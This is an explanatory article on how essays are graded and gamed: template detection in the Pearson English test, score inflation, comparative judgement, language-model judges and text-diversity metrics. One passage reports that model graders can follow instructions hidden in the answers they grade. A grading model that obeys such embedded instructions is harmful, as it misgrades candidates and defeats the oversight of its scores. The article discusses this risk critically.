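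The study concerns the Pearson Test of English, whose results people use to apply for university places, jobs and residency. Most of the authors work for Pearson, which owns the test. They had specialists label 319 essays by how much memorised text each seemed to contain, then trained a program on two-thirds of the essays. The program compares an essay with a list of known templates and with the wording of the question, allowing for small changes. It then works out how much of the text matches neither and is therefore probably the candidate's own.

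The specialists had found heavy template use in 55 of the remaining 106 essays. The program flagged 32 of these and none of the others. Its precision, the share of flagged essays that were flagged correctly, was 100%, and its recall, the share of heavy template users it caught, was 58%. Pearson set it to miss some cheats so that it would flag fewer honest candidates. The sample was small, though. Only 51 essays shouldn't have been flagged, and a program that wrongly flagged one such essay in fifty would still have about a 36% chance of flagging none of them.

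Human graders also have trouble spotting templates, which, like narrowing, are much easier to see across many essays than in one. When two people labelled each of 4,000 essays as templated or not, they agreed on 77%, for a kappa of only .45. A grader seeing a template for the first time usually gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and becomes suspicious only after reading nearly the same sentences in several more essays. By then, the earlier essays that used the template have already been scored.

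After Pearson released its detector, the share of essays flagged fell steadily. Pearson's staff checked recent essays and social media and found that candidates had moved to new templates, while influencers were warning that the "algorithm had changed". Each update of the detector caught more people for a while, until news of the change spread. Samant and colleagues see a good sign in the newer advice from coaches, who are getting close to telling candidates to learn English. Coaches increasingly tell them to address the question, write more than a single word in each blank and avoid errors.

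In August 2025, Pearson gave people a larger part in the scoring by adding human experts to help its software detect copied or unoriginal answers. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, the experts help mark content and use the same rating scales as the software. They see only the answer, not any information about the candidate. Their advantage over the software must therefore come from understanding the answer or recognising a template, and the labelling results suggest that people will often disagree about whether an answer uses a template.

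Pearson also offers practice tests, and its *Updates to PTE Academic* describes three that are scored by the official software. These help honest candidates, but a coach could also use them to find out what a template scores before recommending it. Perelman used ETS's practice website in this way.

### Graders built on language models

BABEL would probably fail against a grader built on a current language model. Such models learn which words are likely to follow which, and BABEL's sentences are extremely unlikely. Even the simple statistical language model in the 2016 version of e-rater could separate nearly all BABEL essays from real ones. However, little evidence has been published on how current models score these essays. A model that can detect gibberish might still give it a high score if a developer asks it to score only sentence variety and vocabulary.

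Fluent, empty essays are a harder test for automated graders. *AI-generated Essays* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found limitations in how e-rater scores essays by popular language models, and recommends new features that capture deeper thinking. A grader that understands the text should be better at noticing that an essay never gets beyond generalities. But unless its developer also shows it other candidates' essays, it will have the same difficulty as a person in recognising a new template. Candidates could also ask a language model to write each of them a different template to memorise, which would make a list of known templates of little use.

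### Separating real gains from false ones

Detectors look for particular tricks. Testing specialists also have a way to estimate how much of a rise in scores is false without knowing which tricks people used. They compare the gain on the test that people prepared for with the gain on an audit test, which measures the same ability but which nobody prepared for:

score inflation = gain on the prepared test − gain on the audit test

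The two tests may use different scales, so both gains need to be measured in standard deviations. Suppose a district's average on the official writing test rises from 50 to 62, and the standard deviation is 20. The gain is 12 / 20 = 0.6. Over the same years, the district's average on an audit test rises from 200 to 206, with a standard deviation of 30, for a gain of 6 / 30 = 0.2. Score inflation is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so two-thirds of the official gain did not carry over to the audit test.

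This can happen without cheating. If teachers spend more time on the kinds of question on the official test and less on everything else, pupils will get better at those questions, but their scores will overstate their overall ability.

In 1991 Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported on a large American school district that had changed its commercial achievement test. Third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year on the new test, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got used to it. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils whose schools no longer prepared them for it. These pupils scored about half a school year lower than those who had taken it when it counted. A large part of the gains on each test was therefore specific to that test.

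Pupils might also try less hard on a test that doesn't count. To check for this, the researchers gave other classes a different version of the current test under the same conditions. The study was of mathematics tests, so its results can't be used to estimate how much essay scores would be inflated.

In a 2014 article, Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak looked for the cause in individual questions from mathematics and English tests in three American states. A small number of the skills in each state's curriculum accounted for a large share of the marks year after year, while others were never tested. Students did better on questions about skills that earlier tests had covered heavily, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on those skills. Examiners may instead have kept testing skills that teachers already considered important. Either way, scores on a predictable test would overstate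 how well students knew the whole curriculum.

An essay rubric is highly predictable because the published criteria usually stay the same from year to year, even though the question changes.

A separate audit test is expensive, and schools may resent giving up time for it. In 2010 Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed building the audit into the official test. Most questions would resemble those of earlier years, and a few would test the same skills in an unfamiliar way. Pupils would take both on the same day with the same marks at stake, so differences in effort would matter much less. If the gap between a school's results on the familiar and unfamiliar questions was much wider than the gap for pupils whose teachers hadn't prepared them for the test, the school's scores would probably be inflated. The examiners would need new audit questions every year, because teachers would soon prepare pupils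 for the old ones.

### What an audit of an essay rubric would involve

An audit would have to change both the task and the grading, because an essay score can be inflated through either. Suppose a school teaches to the main-street rubric for a year. At the beginning and end of the year, pupils write the usual kind of argument essay and do a task they haven't practised, such as a letter to a shopkeeper who opposes the plan. Graders score all the work with the rubric. Other experienced readers, who have never seen the rubric and don't know when the work was written, judge how persuasive each piece is.

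The results might look like this, with gains in standard deviations:

| | Gain by rubric scores | Gain by readers without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Practised argument essay | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Unpractised letter | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The official gain is 0.8, but the gain is only 0.3 when readers who don't know the criteria judge an unfamiliar task, a letter, so score inflation is 0.5. On the argument essays, these readers found a gain of 0.5. The remaining 0.3 of the official gain comes from meeting the criteria in ways that didn't make the essays more persuasive. The gain is another 0.2 lower on the letter, perhaps because pupils had learned a form that didn't suit it.

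An audit with this design could find inflation where there was none. If readers without a rubric disagree more than readers with one, their scores will be more spread out, and the same improvement will look smaller in standard deviations. The school can reduce this problem by averaging several readers' judgements of each piece.

The other trap would hide inflation. If both groups are impressed by length, pupils who learned to pad their work will seem to have really improved. A strict word limit would help. The school could also test individual proxies by taking a sample of finished essays, adding an all-purpose paragraph that raises and answers an objection, and having new graders score both versions. If the added paragraph raises the rubric score but not the readers' opinion of the essay, the criterion for answering objections is too easy to game.

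Hillocks's pupils at Maine West, whose teachers taught to his scoring guide all year, would have been good candidates for an audit. If the school kept the essays, readers who have never seen the guide could still judge how much the pupils' writing improved. Those readers couldn't tell how the pupils would have done on an unfamiliar task, because nobody gave them one.

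## Grading without fixed criteria

Graders without a rubric can produce consistent scores if enough of their grades are averaged. In 1968, 17 American law professors graded the same exam essays with no scoring guide. In *SoK*, a review of ways to grade legal writing, Nagl (2026) puts the reliability of one professor's grades at .58 and that of the average of all 17 at .96.

Averaging would have produced reliable grades even from Diederich's readers, whose grades had a median correlation of only .31. If r is the typical correlation between two graders, the average of n graders has a reliability of about nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). That comes to .73 for six of Diederich's readers and .96 for all 53.

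Paying six people to grade every essay is expensive, though, so critics of rubrics need a quicker way to pool opinions. They also hope that students with no list of criteria to satisfy will write in more varied ways, but averaging grades doesn't guarantee this.

### From choices to a scale

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two scripts and says only which is better. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Assessing extended writing* explains the method using shades of blue. Most people struggle to rate how dark a shade is on a scale of 1 to 10, but they can easily pick the darker of two.

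The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the theory of comparative judgement in the 1920s, and Alastair Pollitt of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment later applied it to school exams. Pollitt's main argument, as Kimbell (2021) recounts it in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, is that a judge's personal standard cancels out. A harsh judge may think two main-street essays are poor and a lenient one may think both are good, but they can still agree on which is better.

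Software shows each judge a series of pairs, so that every script meets several others in front of several judges. A statistical formula called the Bradley-Terry model then turns the choices into scores. If script A has score a and script B has score b, the model gives the probability that a judge will prefer A as:

P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

Here e is about 2.718. Two scripts with equal scores each win half the time. If A is one unit ahead, its chance of winning is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%. If A is two units ahead, its chance is about 88%.

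The computer looks for the set of scores that makes the judges' actual choices most probable. Suppose judges prefer A to B 73 times out of 100, and B to C 73 times out of 100. The model puts A one unit above B and B one unit above C. It therefore predicts that A would beat C about 88% of the time, although nobody has compared them. Only the gaps matter, so analysts can set the average score to zero and convert the results to ordinary marks later. (Developers of language models use the same formula to train reward models on people's choices between two answers.)

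Simply counting wins would underrate a script that happened to be compared with strong ones. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that counting wins worked almost as well as the Bradley-Terry model when judges had compared every pair, but slightly less well when they had compared only some. Judges nearly always compare only some, because 1,000 scripts make 499,500 pairs.

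### What a reliable score costs

Researchers usually report *scale separation reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between scripts. Kimbell's team at Goldsmiths, University of London, had 28 judges compare 357 portfolios, each recording seven hours of a pupil's design work. The judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of those possible. The standard deviation of the scores was about 4.45 times their average uncertainty, so reliability was 1 − 1/4.45², or .95.

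A meta-analysis of 49 comparative judgement exercises found that reaching a reliability of .70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and reaching .90 takes 26 to 37. Each comparison covers two pieces, so 1,000 essays need 5,000 to 7,000 comparisons for a reliability of .70 and 13,000 to 18,500 for .90.

Schools can share that work. Wheadon, Barmby and colleagues (2020), in *A comparative judgement approach to the large-scale assessment of primary writing*, describe a 2017–18 assessment in which teachers judged writing by 55,599 primary pupils in England. Average reliability ranged from .85 to .91 across year groups. The researchers used "anchoring" to stop teachers from inflating their own pupils' scores. Wheadon works for No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools. Its trials started with 256 pupils in 2016, according to No More Marking's *8 years of maintaining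 standards in Primary Writing in England & Wales*.

The education magazine Tes reported on a study co-written by Daisy Christodoulou, also of No More Marking. With the government's rubric, a teacher and a senior moderator had a 70% chance of giving a piece of writing the same grade. With comparative judgement, the figure was 88%. But comparative judgement pools many teachers' opinions, so the improvement doesn't show that choosing between two pieces is better than using a rubric.

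In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher separated the two effects. They started with 150 essays from the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at 16. Seventeen examiners had already marked every essay in the usual way. Benton and Gallacher turned those marks into imaginary comparisons, in which an essay won if an examiner had given it a higher mark than the other essay. They then fitted the same kind of model to these wins as to real comparisons.

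Scores from imaginary comparisons predicted pupils' other English results about as well as scores from real ones, so much of the benefit came from collecting many judgements and adjusting for harsh or lenient examiners. Real comparisons took about as much examiner time as having three people mark each essay, but predicted other results only about as well as having two people do so.

Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, reached a similar conclusion about cost. They also tried "levels-only" marking, in which examiners choose a level for each of two broad criteria but not an exact mark within that level. The last column below shows the correlation with pupils' marks on a similar essay in another exam.

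| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner, full mark scheme | 1 | 149 | .50 to .73, from other studies | .60 to .64 |
| Comparative judgement | 10 | 304 | .75 | .71 |
| Comparative judgement | about 19 | 568 | .87 | .74 |
| Levels only, three examiners | 3 | 157 | .84 | .71 |

Three examiners using a simplified rubric did about as well as comparative judgement with ten comparisons per essay, in half the time. Each method was tested on a different set of essays, and the reliability figures are on different scales, so small differences in the table mean little. The difference in hours is more meaningful, although the hours exclude training and supervision, which comparative judgement may need less of.

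Judges in that study took 3.65 minutes per pair. No More Marking reports 27 to 34 seconds per decision in its own assessments. A judge would have to read 2,000 words a minute to finish two 500-word essays in 30 seconds, so either its pupils write much shorter pieces or its judges skim.

### Bramley's objection to adaptive pairing

Comparing a very good script with a very bad one gives the model almost no information, because the result is predictable. Early developers therefore made the software *adaptive*, meaning that it used the results so far to choose closely matched pairs. The Goldsmiths software first paired scripts with the same number of wins, as in a chess tournament, and later paired scripts about 0.67 units apart, a gap at which the better script should win two times out of three.

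Exercises using adaptive comparative judgement have reported high reliability. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported .97 for 564 geography essays. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment suspected that the adaptive pairing itself produced some of this reliability. Simulations in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) produced values above .8 even from random data.

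Suppose every judge decides by tossing a coin. Some scripts win their first few comparisons by luck, and the software matches them with other lucky scripts. One script beats a second, which has beaten a third, and so on down to the unluckiest, so the model scores the first far above the last. If judges compared those two directly, each would win about half the time, which would expose the mistake, but adaptive software rarely pairs scripts with such different scores. The scores spread out, and the reliability formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality.

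Adaptive pairing can inflate reliability estimates even when judges don't choose at random. Benton and Gallacher report a reliability of .97 for an adaptive exercise on their 150 essays and .72 for one with random pairs. Researchers used judges' comparisons of every possible pair in a subset of the essays to correct the .97 to .84. The random exercise predicted pupils' other results slightly better, despite its lower reliability.

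A more convincing check is to have two separate panels judge the same work, then correlate their scores. Kimbell describes two mathematics studies in which the panels' scores correlated at .86 and .87, close to the reported reliability of about .9. For essays from the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification, the reported reliability was .95, but the panels' scores correlated at only .64. Researchers with only one panel can split it in half and correlate the scores from each half. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, describe this split-halves method as one of two widely used reliability estimates.

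The team running the adaptive software accepted the criticism and in 2018 recommended pairing scripts at least 1.5 units apart and ignoring the reliability figure until each script had been through 15 rounds at that gap. Kimbell, who helped to create the method, reports that Bramley thought this sensible but still asked whether adaptivity was worth the trouble, since random pairing is slower but safe. No More Marking stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme, according to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024). Bramley's objection is a good reason to distrust the highest published reliability figures, but it doesn't apply to studies that pair scripts at random, such as Walland and Benton's.

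### Language models as judges

Comparison has done better in newer work on legal writing. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored answers with expert-written rubrics and also compared answers in pairs. The average rank correlation with the intended order of quality was .91 for comparisons and .15 for rubric scores, and the comparisons took less than half the time. Language models acting as judges showed the same pattern.

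The advantage looks smaller for single judgements. Comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time and rubrics 54%, when guessing would give 50%. Much of the advantage again came from pooling judgements. Still, 54% is poor for rubrics that legal experts had written for each task. Perhaps all three versions contained most of the listed points and differed in ways nobody had listed, which would fit Sadler's argument. Or the instructions may have mainly changed the polish of the answers, which lawyers noticed when comparing two documents. The second explanation is less likely because an attorney with over 30 years' experience had judged the differences realistic.

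No More Marking also found that language models are better at comparing pieces of writing than at marking them. When it asked a model to mark each piece, the model made baffling errors. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports a trial that used comparisons instead, with 5,251 pupils in their first year of secondary school. The model agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. Human judges had agreed with each other 87% of the time in an earlier assessment. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports a later assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 schools, in which the model agreed with 83% of 133,983 human decisions.

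No More Marking now recommends that models make 90% of the decisions. By February 2026 it had used them to assess nearly half a million pieces of writing (*Solving marking at scale!*, 2026). It says it has not yet found a major disagreement in which the model was wrong. The weak point is an earlier step, in which a model transcribes the pupil's handwriting and sometimes improves the writing.

These are the company's own figures, and average agreement is a poor measure of how well a model judges unusual work. If one piece in a hundred is strikingly original, a model could misjudge every such piece and still agree with people 83% of the time.

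Pooling also works differently when one model makes most of the choices. Averaging many teachers' judgments reduces the influence of each teacher's quirks, because the quirks differ. Asking the same model 18 times reduces its random errors but not its consistent biases. For example, Nagl notes that model judges tend to favour long answers, and repetition would not remove that bias.

Using several models as judges would help if their preferences differed. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model with a term for each judge to estimate the judges' reliability and the ranking together. The reliability estimates closely track how consistent each judge is, meaning whether a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But a judge that always preferred ornate prose would be perfectly consistent, so this method could rate it as reliable.

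Researchers at the University of Cambridge (2026) warn that relying heavily on current models to grade undergraduates would make grades more alike, undervalue brilliant work and favour style over substance. Their warning is about AI marking in general, and comparing pieces of work with each other may reduce some of these problems. The warning is a reason to check models' grading of the best and most unusual work separately from the rest.

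### Consensual assessment and dynamic criteria mapping

The psychologist Teresa Amabile developed *consensual assessment* for research on creativity. Experts in a field, such as poets for a set of poems, independently rate each piece for creativity according to their own sense of the word. They rate the pieces relative to one another, without shared criteria or training. The researcher checks that the ratings agree well enough and then averages them. In Amabile's view, a product is creative to the extent that suitable experts independently agree that it is.

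This lets originality count toward the score, which many rubrics don't. However, it needs several experts to judge every piece, and its definition depends on their agreement. A poem that half the experts find brilliant and half find silly will get a middling rating.

Broad wanted to find out what readers value before anyone decides what they should value. In *dynamic criteria mapping*, teachers in a writing programme discuss student texts and explain why they would pass or fail them. Researchers record the discussions and map how the qualities the teachers mention relate to each other. The map can include matters outside the text, such as how much a student has improved. Teachers then debate the map, revise it and show it to students. Diederich's team had collected similar evidence, but Broad would publish the disagreements instead of training readers to agree.

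Martins (2008), in *Scoring Rubrics and the Material Conditions of Our Relations with Students*, quotes Broad's hope of showing students "the complexity, ambiguity, and context-sensitivity" of judging writing. Martins sympathised and had avoided rubrics for years, but started using them at a Californian university where class limits had risen from 22 to 27. A part-time teacher there who took on a fifth class could have 135 students. Few teachers with that workload have time to discuss, transcribe and map their values, and they would still have to grade the papers.

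### Would students write in more varied ways?

Walland and Benton, Benton and Gallacher, and Yang and colleagues all compared grading methods on work that already existed. The GCSE pupils had written their essays for examiners who would use an ordinary mark scheme. These studies therefore can't show whether pupils would write differently if they expected judges to compare their essays instead.

Benton and Gallacher's study gives some idea of what the judges would reward. The scores from random comparisons correlated at .80 with the average marks of the 17 examiners. The correlation would have been about .85 if both methods measured exactly the same thing and the average marks were perfectly reliable. Essay length was also related to scores similarly under both methods. A pupil would therefore have had little reason to write differently for the judges than for the examiners.

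Those judges were experienced markers of the same exam, so they may have been applying its mark scheme from memory. Comparative judgement also often uses written criteria. Walland and Benton told their judges to go by instinct, but also to be guided by the exam's official objectives. No More Marking typically gives its AI judges criteria too.

Removing the criteria entirely would help some unusual work. If the pupil who described a single day on the main street impresses nearly every judge, her piece wins its comparisons and gets a high score without having to fit a row in the rubric. But if half the judges love it and half think she hasn't answered the question, it wins about half its comparisons against average essays and gets the same average score as a dull essay that nobody objects to, so a cautious pupil would still write the ordinary argument.

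The software can flag scripts that divide the judges, but someone must decide what to do with them. Walland and Benton kept the flagged scripts, since every pupil in a real exam needs a score. They removed the data of one judge whose choices fitted poorly with the others', and noted that in a real exam that judge would have been helped or stopped from judging. This is sensible quality control, but it also pushes judges towards the majority's taste, much as training markers to use a rubric does.

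Judges can share a prejudice, and high agreement between them wouldn't reveal it. In a 1996 study of spoken English that Benton and Gallacher cite, Pollitt and a colleague found signs that candidates' personalities, looks and nationalities influenced judges who compared videos.

Pupils and teachers can learn what judges like by studying the scripts that win, as Texas teachers learned what "elaboration" meant from sample essays. A reliable scale requires judges to have stable preferences, and a coach can teach those. Learning them from examples takes longer than reading a list of criteria, so a formula may spread more slowly.

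Comparing essays with each other does discourage formulaic writing in one way. Under a rubric, every pupil can earn the same marks for an all-purpose paragraph that answers an objection. In a comparison, that paragraph gives an essay no advantage over another that also contains it, and judges who see it repeatedly may tire of it. Pupils would then have a reason to add something their classmates hadn't thought of, although leaving the paragraph out might still put them at a disadvantage.

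Another risk is that answers can be written to trick model judges. Nagl notes that these judges can follow instructions hidden in the answer they are grading. When a reader asked about tricks, No More Marking replied that people make 10% of the decisions, so every script gets two human readings, which should catch any tricks. That should work for a crude instruction to give full marks, but less well for a phrase that merely makes the model rate the answer higher.

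Pupils also get less explanation from comparative judgement. A pupil can't tell what to fix from a score of 0.8 units above average. Nagl rates pairwise comparison poorly on giving reasons, providing feedback and allowing the examiner control, and notes that German law entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for their grade. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons are harder to audit once a model has combined them.

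One remedy is to ask pupils to be the judges. Kimbell describes how pupils who compare two pieces start discussing what "better" means, with the evidence in front of them. *Pair2Score* (2026) reports that researchers have also tried to explain comparative scores by predicting the same essays' rubric scores. No More Marking is working on a religious education project in which a model will judge first and then list the typical features of the best and weakest writing. The list could give pupils useful feedback and teachers a quick version of Broad's map, but it would also give next year's pupils criteria to write to.

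## How to measure the diversity of a set of texts

Narrowing is a property of a set of texts, so marks for individual texts don't measure it. A teacher who gives thirty main-street essays full marks can't tell from the marks whether they make thirty different arguments or repeat the same one. Automated scores have the same limitation. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites an AI system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

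### Variety of what, and among whom

People interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) did not agree on when texts count as similar, because texts can vary in several ways at once. One person had asked a language model for stories about a boy and his pet. Every story was about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and the person asked whether that made the stories similar even if the plots all differed.

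Texts can vary in wording, ideas, structure and viewpoint. Two essays about closing a main street differ only in wording if one says the closure would prevent accidents and the other says it would make people safer. They differ in ideas if the second essay is about shop rents instead. Structure is the order and form of the parts, so a five-paragraph essay differs in structure from an account of a single day on the street. Viewpoint is whose position the writer takes, such as a shopkeeper's or a bus driver's.

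A set of texts can include many viewpoints but few ideas. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) point out that a system can represent every group equally and still pass on only a small part of what the groups know. For example, students could write as shopkeepers, cyclists and residents but all make the same complaint about parking.

The diversity of a set of texts also depends on whether they come from one writer or many. One person asked repeatedly for the best car to buy will probably give the same answer each time, but eight people may name eight different cars. Similarly, a class's essays can be varied even if each pupil follows a personal formula. But if all the pupils get their essays from one language model, the essays can vary no more than the model's own outputs do, unless the pupils change the prompt or edit the essay.

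### Counting repeated wording

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the share of them that are different:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The sentences "Cars make the street noisy" and "Cars make the street dangerous" each contain four pairs of neighbouring words, and three of the pairs appear in both. Together they have five different pairs out of eight, so distinct-2 is 5/8, or 0.63.

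Self-BLEU borrows a score called BLEU, which developers of translation software use to compare a translation with a reference. Here each text takes a turn as the translation, with the other texts as references:

self-BLEU = average of BLEU(text, the other texts)

BLEU usually combines the shares of a text's single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs that also occur in the references. For either example sentence, those shares are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Their product is 0.2, and the BLEU score is the fourth root of that, about 0.67. BLEU also penalises texts shorter than the reference, which doesn't matter here. A high self-BLEU means the texts are alike.

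The third measure uses file compression. Programs such as gzip shorten a file by storing repeated passages only once, so a repetitive set of texts shrinks more:

compression ratio = size of the original file / size of the compressed file

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends this ratio because it is quick to compute and correlates closely with most other counts of repetition. (The paper's prose describes the ratio upside down, but its formula and results use this version.) The paper also computes the ratio after replacing every word with its part of speech, which exposes repeated sentence patterns even when the words differ. The part-of-speech ratio showed more differences between news summaries by journalists and by language models than any other score tested.

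A diversity measure that compares only wording would not detect that every essay in a class follows the same five-paragraph structure. To detect that, someone would have to label what each paragraph does and compare the sequences across essays.

### Comparing meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents meaning, like those Cahill and colleagues used for words, but here each list stands for a whole text. The usual way to compare two embeddings is by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For N texts with embeddings e₁ to e_N, the mean pairwise distance is:

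mean pairwise distance = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

The sum covers each pair of texts once.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took a different approach from ecology, where researchers calculate the "effective number" of species in a habitat. A forest with ten species, one of which makes up nearly all the trees, has an effective number not much above one. To do the same for texts, start with a table K of the similarity between every two texts, with 1s on the diagonal. Divide it by N and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_N, which always add up to 1. If the texts fall into groups of duplicates, the eigenvalues above zero are simply the share of texts in each group. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

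Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Suppose four pupils hand in essays, and any two essays are either duplicates (similarity 1) or completely different (similarity 0). If the essays form two pairs of duplicates, four of the six pairings are of different essays, so the mean pairwise distance is 4/6, or 0.67. The eigenvalues are ½ and ½, and the Vendi score is 2. If three essays are identical and one is different, the mean distance is 3/6, or 0.50. The eigenvalues are ¾ and ¼, and the Vendi score is about 1.75. The table adds a third measure, Chamfer distance, which is the average distance from each text to the one most like it.

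| Four essays | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three identical, one different | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |
| All different | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The Vendi score is easier to interpret than mean pairwise distance, because a score of 2 means the set is as varied as two completely different essays. Mean pairwise distance also becomes less sensitive as variety grows. It is 0.50 in a very large set spread evenly over two ideas. With four ideas it rises to 0.75, with eight to 0.88 and with sixteen to 0.94, while the Vendi score doubles at each step.

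Averaging over pairs can also hide a difference in diversity. Suppose four pupils write for or against closing the street, as a letter or as a speech. Two texts have similarity 1 if they share both side and form, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. One class produces all four combinations. Another produces two letters in favour and two speeches against. Both classes have a mean pairwise distance of 0.67, but their Vendi scores are 2.83 and 2.

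The Vendi Score can also give more or less weight to rare texts. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of measures from ecology. For three identical essays and one different essay, these measures range from 2, when the different essay counts as much as the other three together, to 1.33, when only the size of the largest group matters.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how far apart the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly by diversity. They advise against using mean pairwise distance at all, though it is the most popular of the 21. Graph entropy, which treats the texts as a network, did best overall, with an average correlation of .88 with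 the correct ranking, compared with .77 for the Vendi score.

Their advice may not carry over to a class of thirty. They recommend Chamfer distance for counting topics, but in the table above it scores two pairs of duplicates no higher than four identical essays. A similar problem appears in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025), which used a language model to build sets of four sentences. Chamfer distance averaged 3.1 for sets of two sentences with a paraphrase of each, and 9.5 for sets of one sentence with two paraphrases and an unrelated sentence. Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score ranked the two kinds of set in the opposite order. Su and colleagues also tested only single sentences, and an essay contains many.

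### Counting different answers that are good enough

None of these measures accounts for quality, so a class could raise its score by writing nonsense. *NoveltyBench*, by Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), counts useful differences instead. Its 1,100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", each have many acceptable answers. Two answers count as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one.

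The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on them. The classifier sorts k answers from a model into groups, and distinct_k is the number of groups. It agreed with people on 79% of 100 new pairs according to the main text, or 71% according to the appendix. Its mistakes add up because it compares each new answer with one from every existing group. If it wrongly matched one in ten pairs of different answers, a new answer unlike any of six existing groups would still have about a 47% chance of being put in one of them. The count is therefore probably least accurate for the most varied sets.

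A second score includes quality. It assumes that a user who has read an answer asks for another with probability p, which the researchers set at 0.8:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is another model's estimate of the quality of the i-th answer, from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an old one. Utility and the number of distinct answers can rank models differently. The model with the most distinct answers, 6.7 out of 10, had a lower utility than one with 5.7.

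The utility score also depends on the order of the answers. Suppose a model gives three answers of quality 8, one of which is a repeat. Utility is 5.4 if the repeat comes second and 5.9 if it comes third. Counting order makes sense for a user who may stop reading, but not for someone who wants to know what a set contains. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) objects to this order dependence and proposes "diversity coverage", which measures how much of the range of valid answers a set covers, regardless of order.

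Coverage is easiest to calculate with a list of the valid answers. Kirsten and colleagues give the example of the 200 or more known proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers. No such list exists for an essay question, so researchers have to group the answers by type. A simpler option is to discard bad texts before measuring variety. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, where they train a model to rewrite worked solutions. They calculate mean pairwise distance only among rewrites that pass a check of the answer and the reasoning, and set diversity to zero if fewer than two pass.

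Researchers can also ask a language model which of two sets is more varied. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala tried this with GPT-4o, it chose the second set 87% of the time, even though the order was random. They got better results by having it rate each set from 1 to 5 five times and averaging the ratings. The preferences based on these averages matched those of human annotators 81% of the time on 70 pairs of sets.

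### Scoring originality by rarity

Educational testing already has a way to give a pupil credit for being different from the rest. In the 1960s the American psychologist E. Paul Torrance (not the Harry Torrance who wrote about criteria compliance) published tests of creative thinking with tasks such as listing unusual uses for a common object. Scorers count a pupil's ideas and give originality points only for those that aren't on a list of answers earlier test-takers often gave. Pupils who list more ideas tend to have more rare ones, so the originality score partly measures how much they wrote.

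PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), assessed creative thinking in 2022. Some tasks asked for several ideas that differed from one another, and others asked for one original idea. In the originality tasks, coders first checked that the answer fitted the task, then compared it with the conventional themes in a coding guide. An answer counted as original if it fell outside those themes, and could also count if it treated one of them in an unusual way.

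Calculating one pupil's originality score requires other people's answers for comparison. If the list of common answers used for scoring is fixed, the scores will miss narrowing that happens later. For example, if a coach teaches a thousand pupils the same odd use for a brick, they will all earn originality points for it until someone updates the list.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoids this by recalculating rarity from the current answers. Parikh gave 105 language models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", asked for one word, and repeated each prompt up to eight times. An answer's score, called its surprisal, depends on how often all the *other* models gave it:

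surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' answers)

An answer scores 1 bit if it matches half of the others' answers, and 6.6 bits if it matches one in a hundred. A small adjustment keeps the score finite when it matches none. Parikh also counts how many different answers each model gives, because a model can give unusual answers without varying them. For example, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs. The method needs no embeddings or judge, but it can't compare arguments or structure because the answers are one word long.

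### What can mislead

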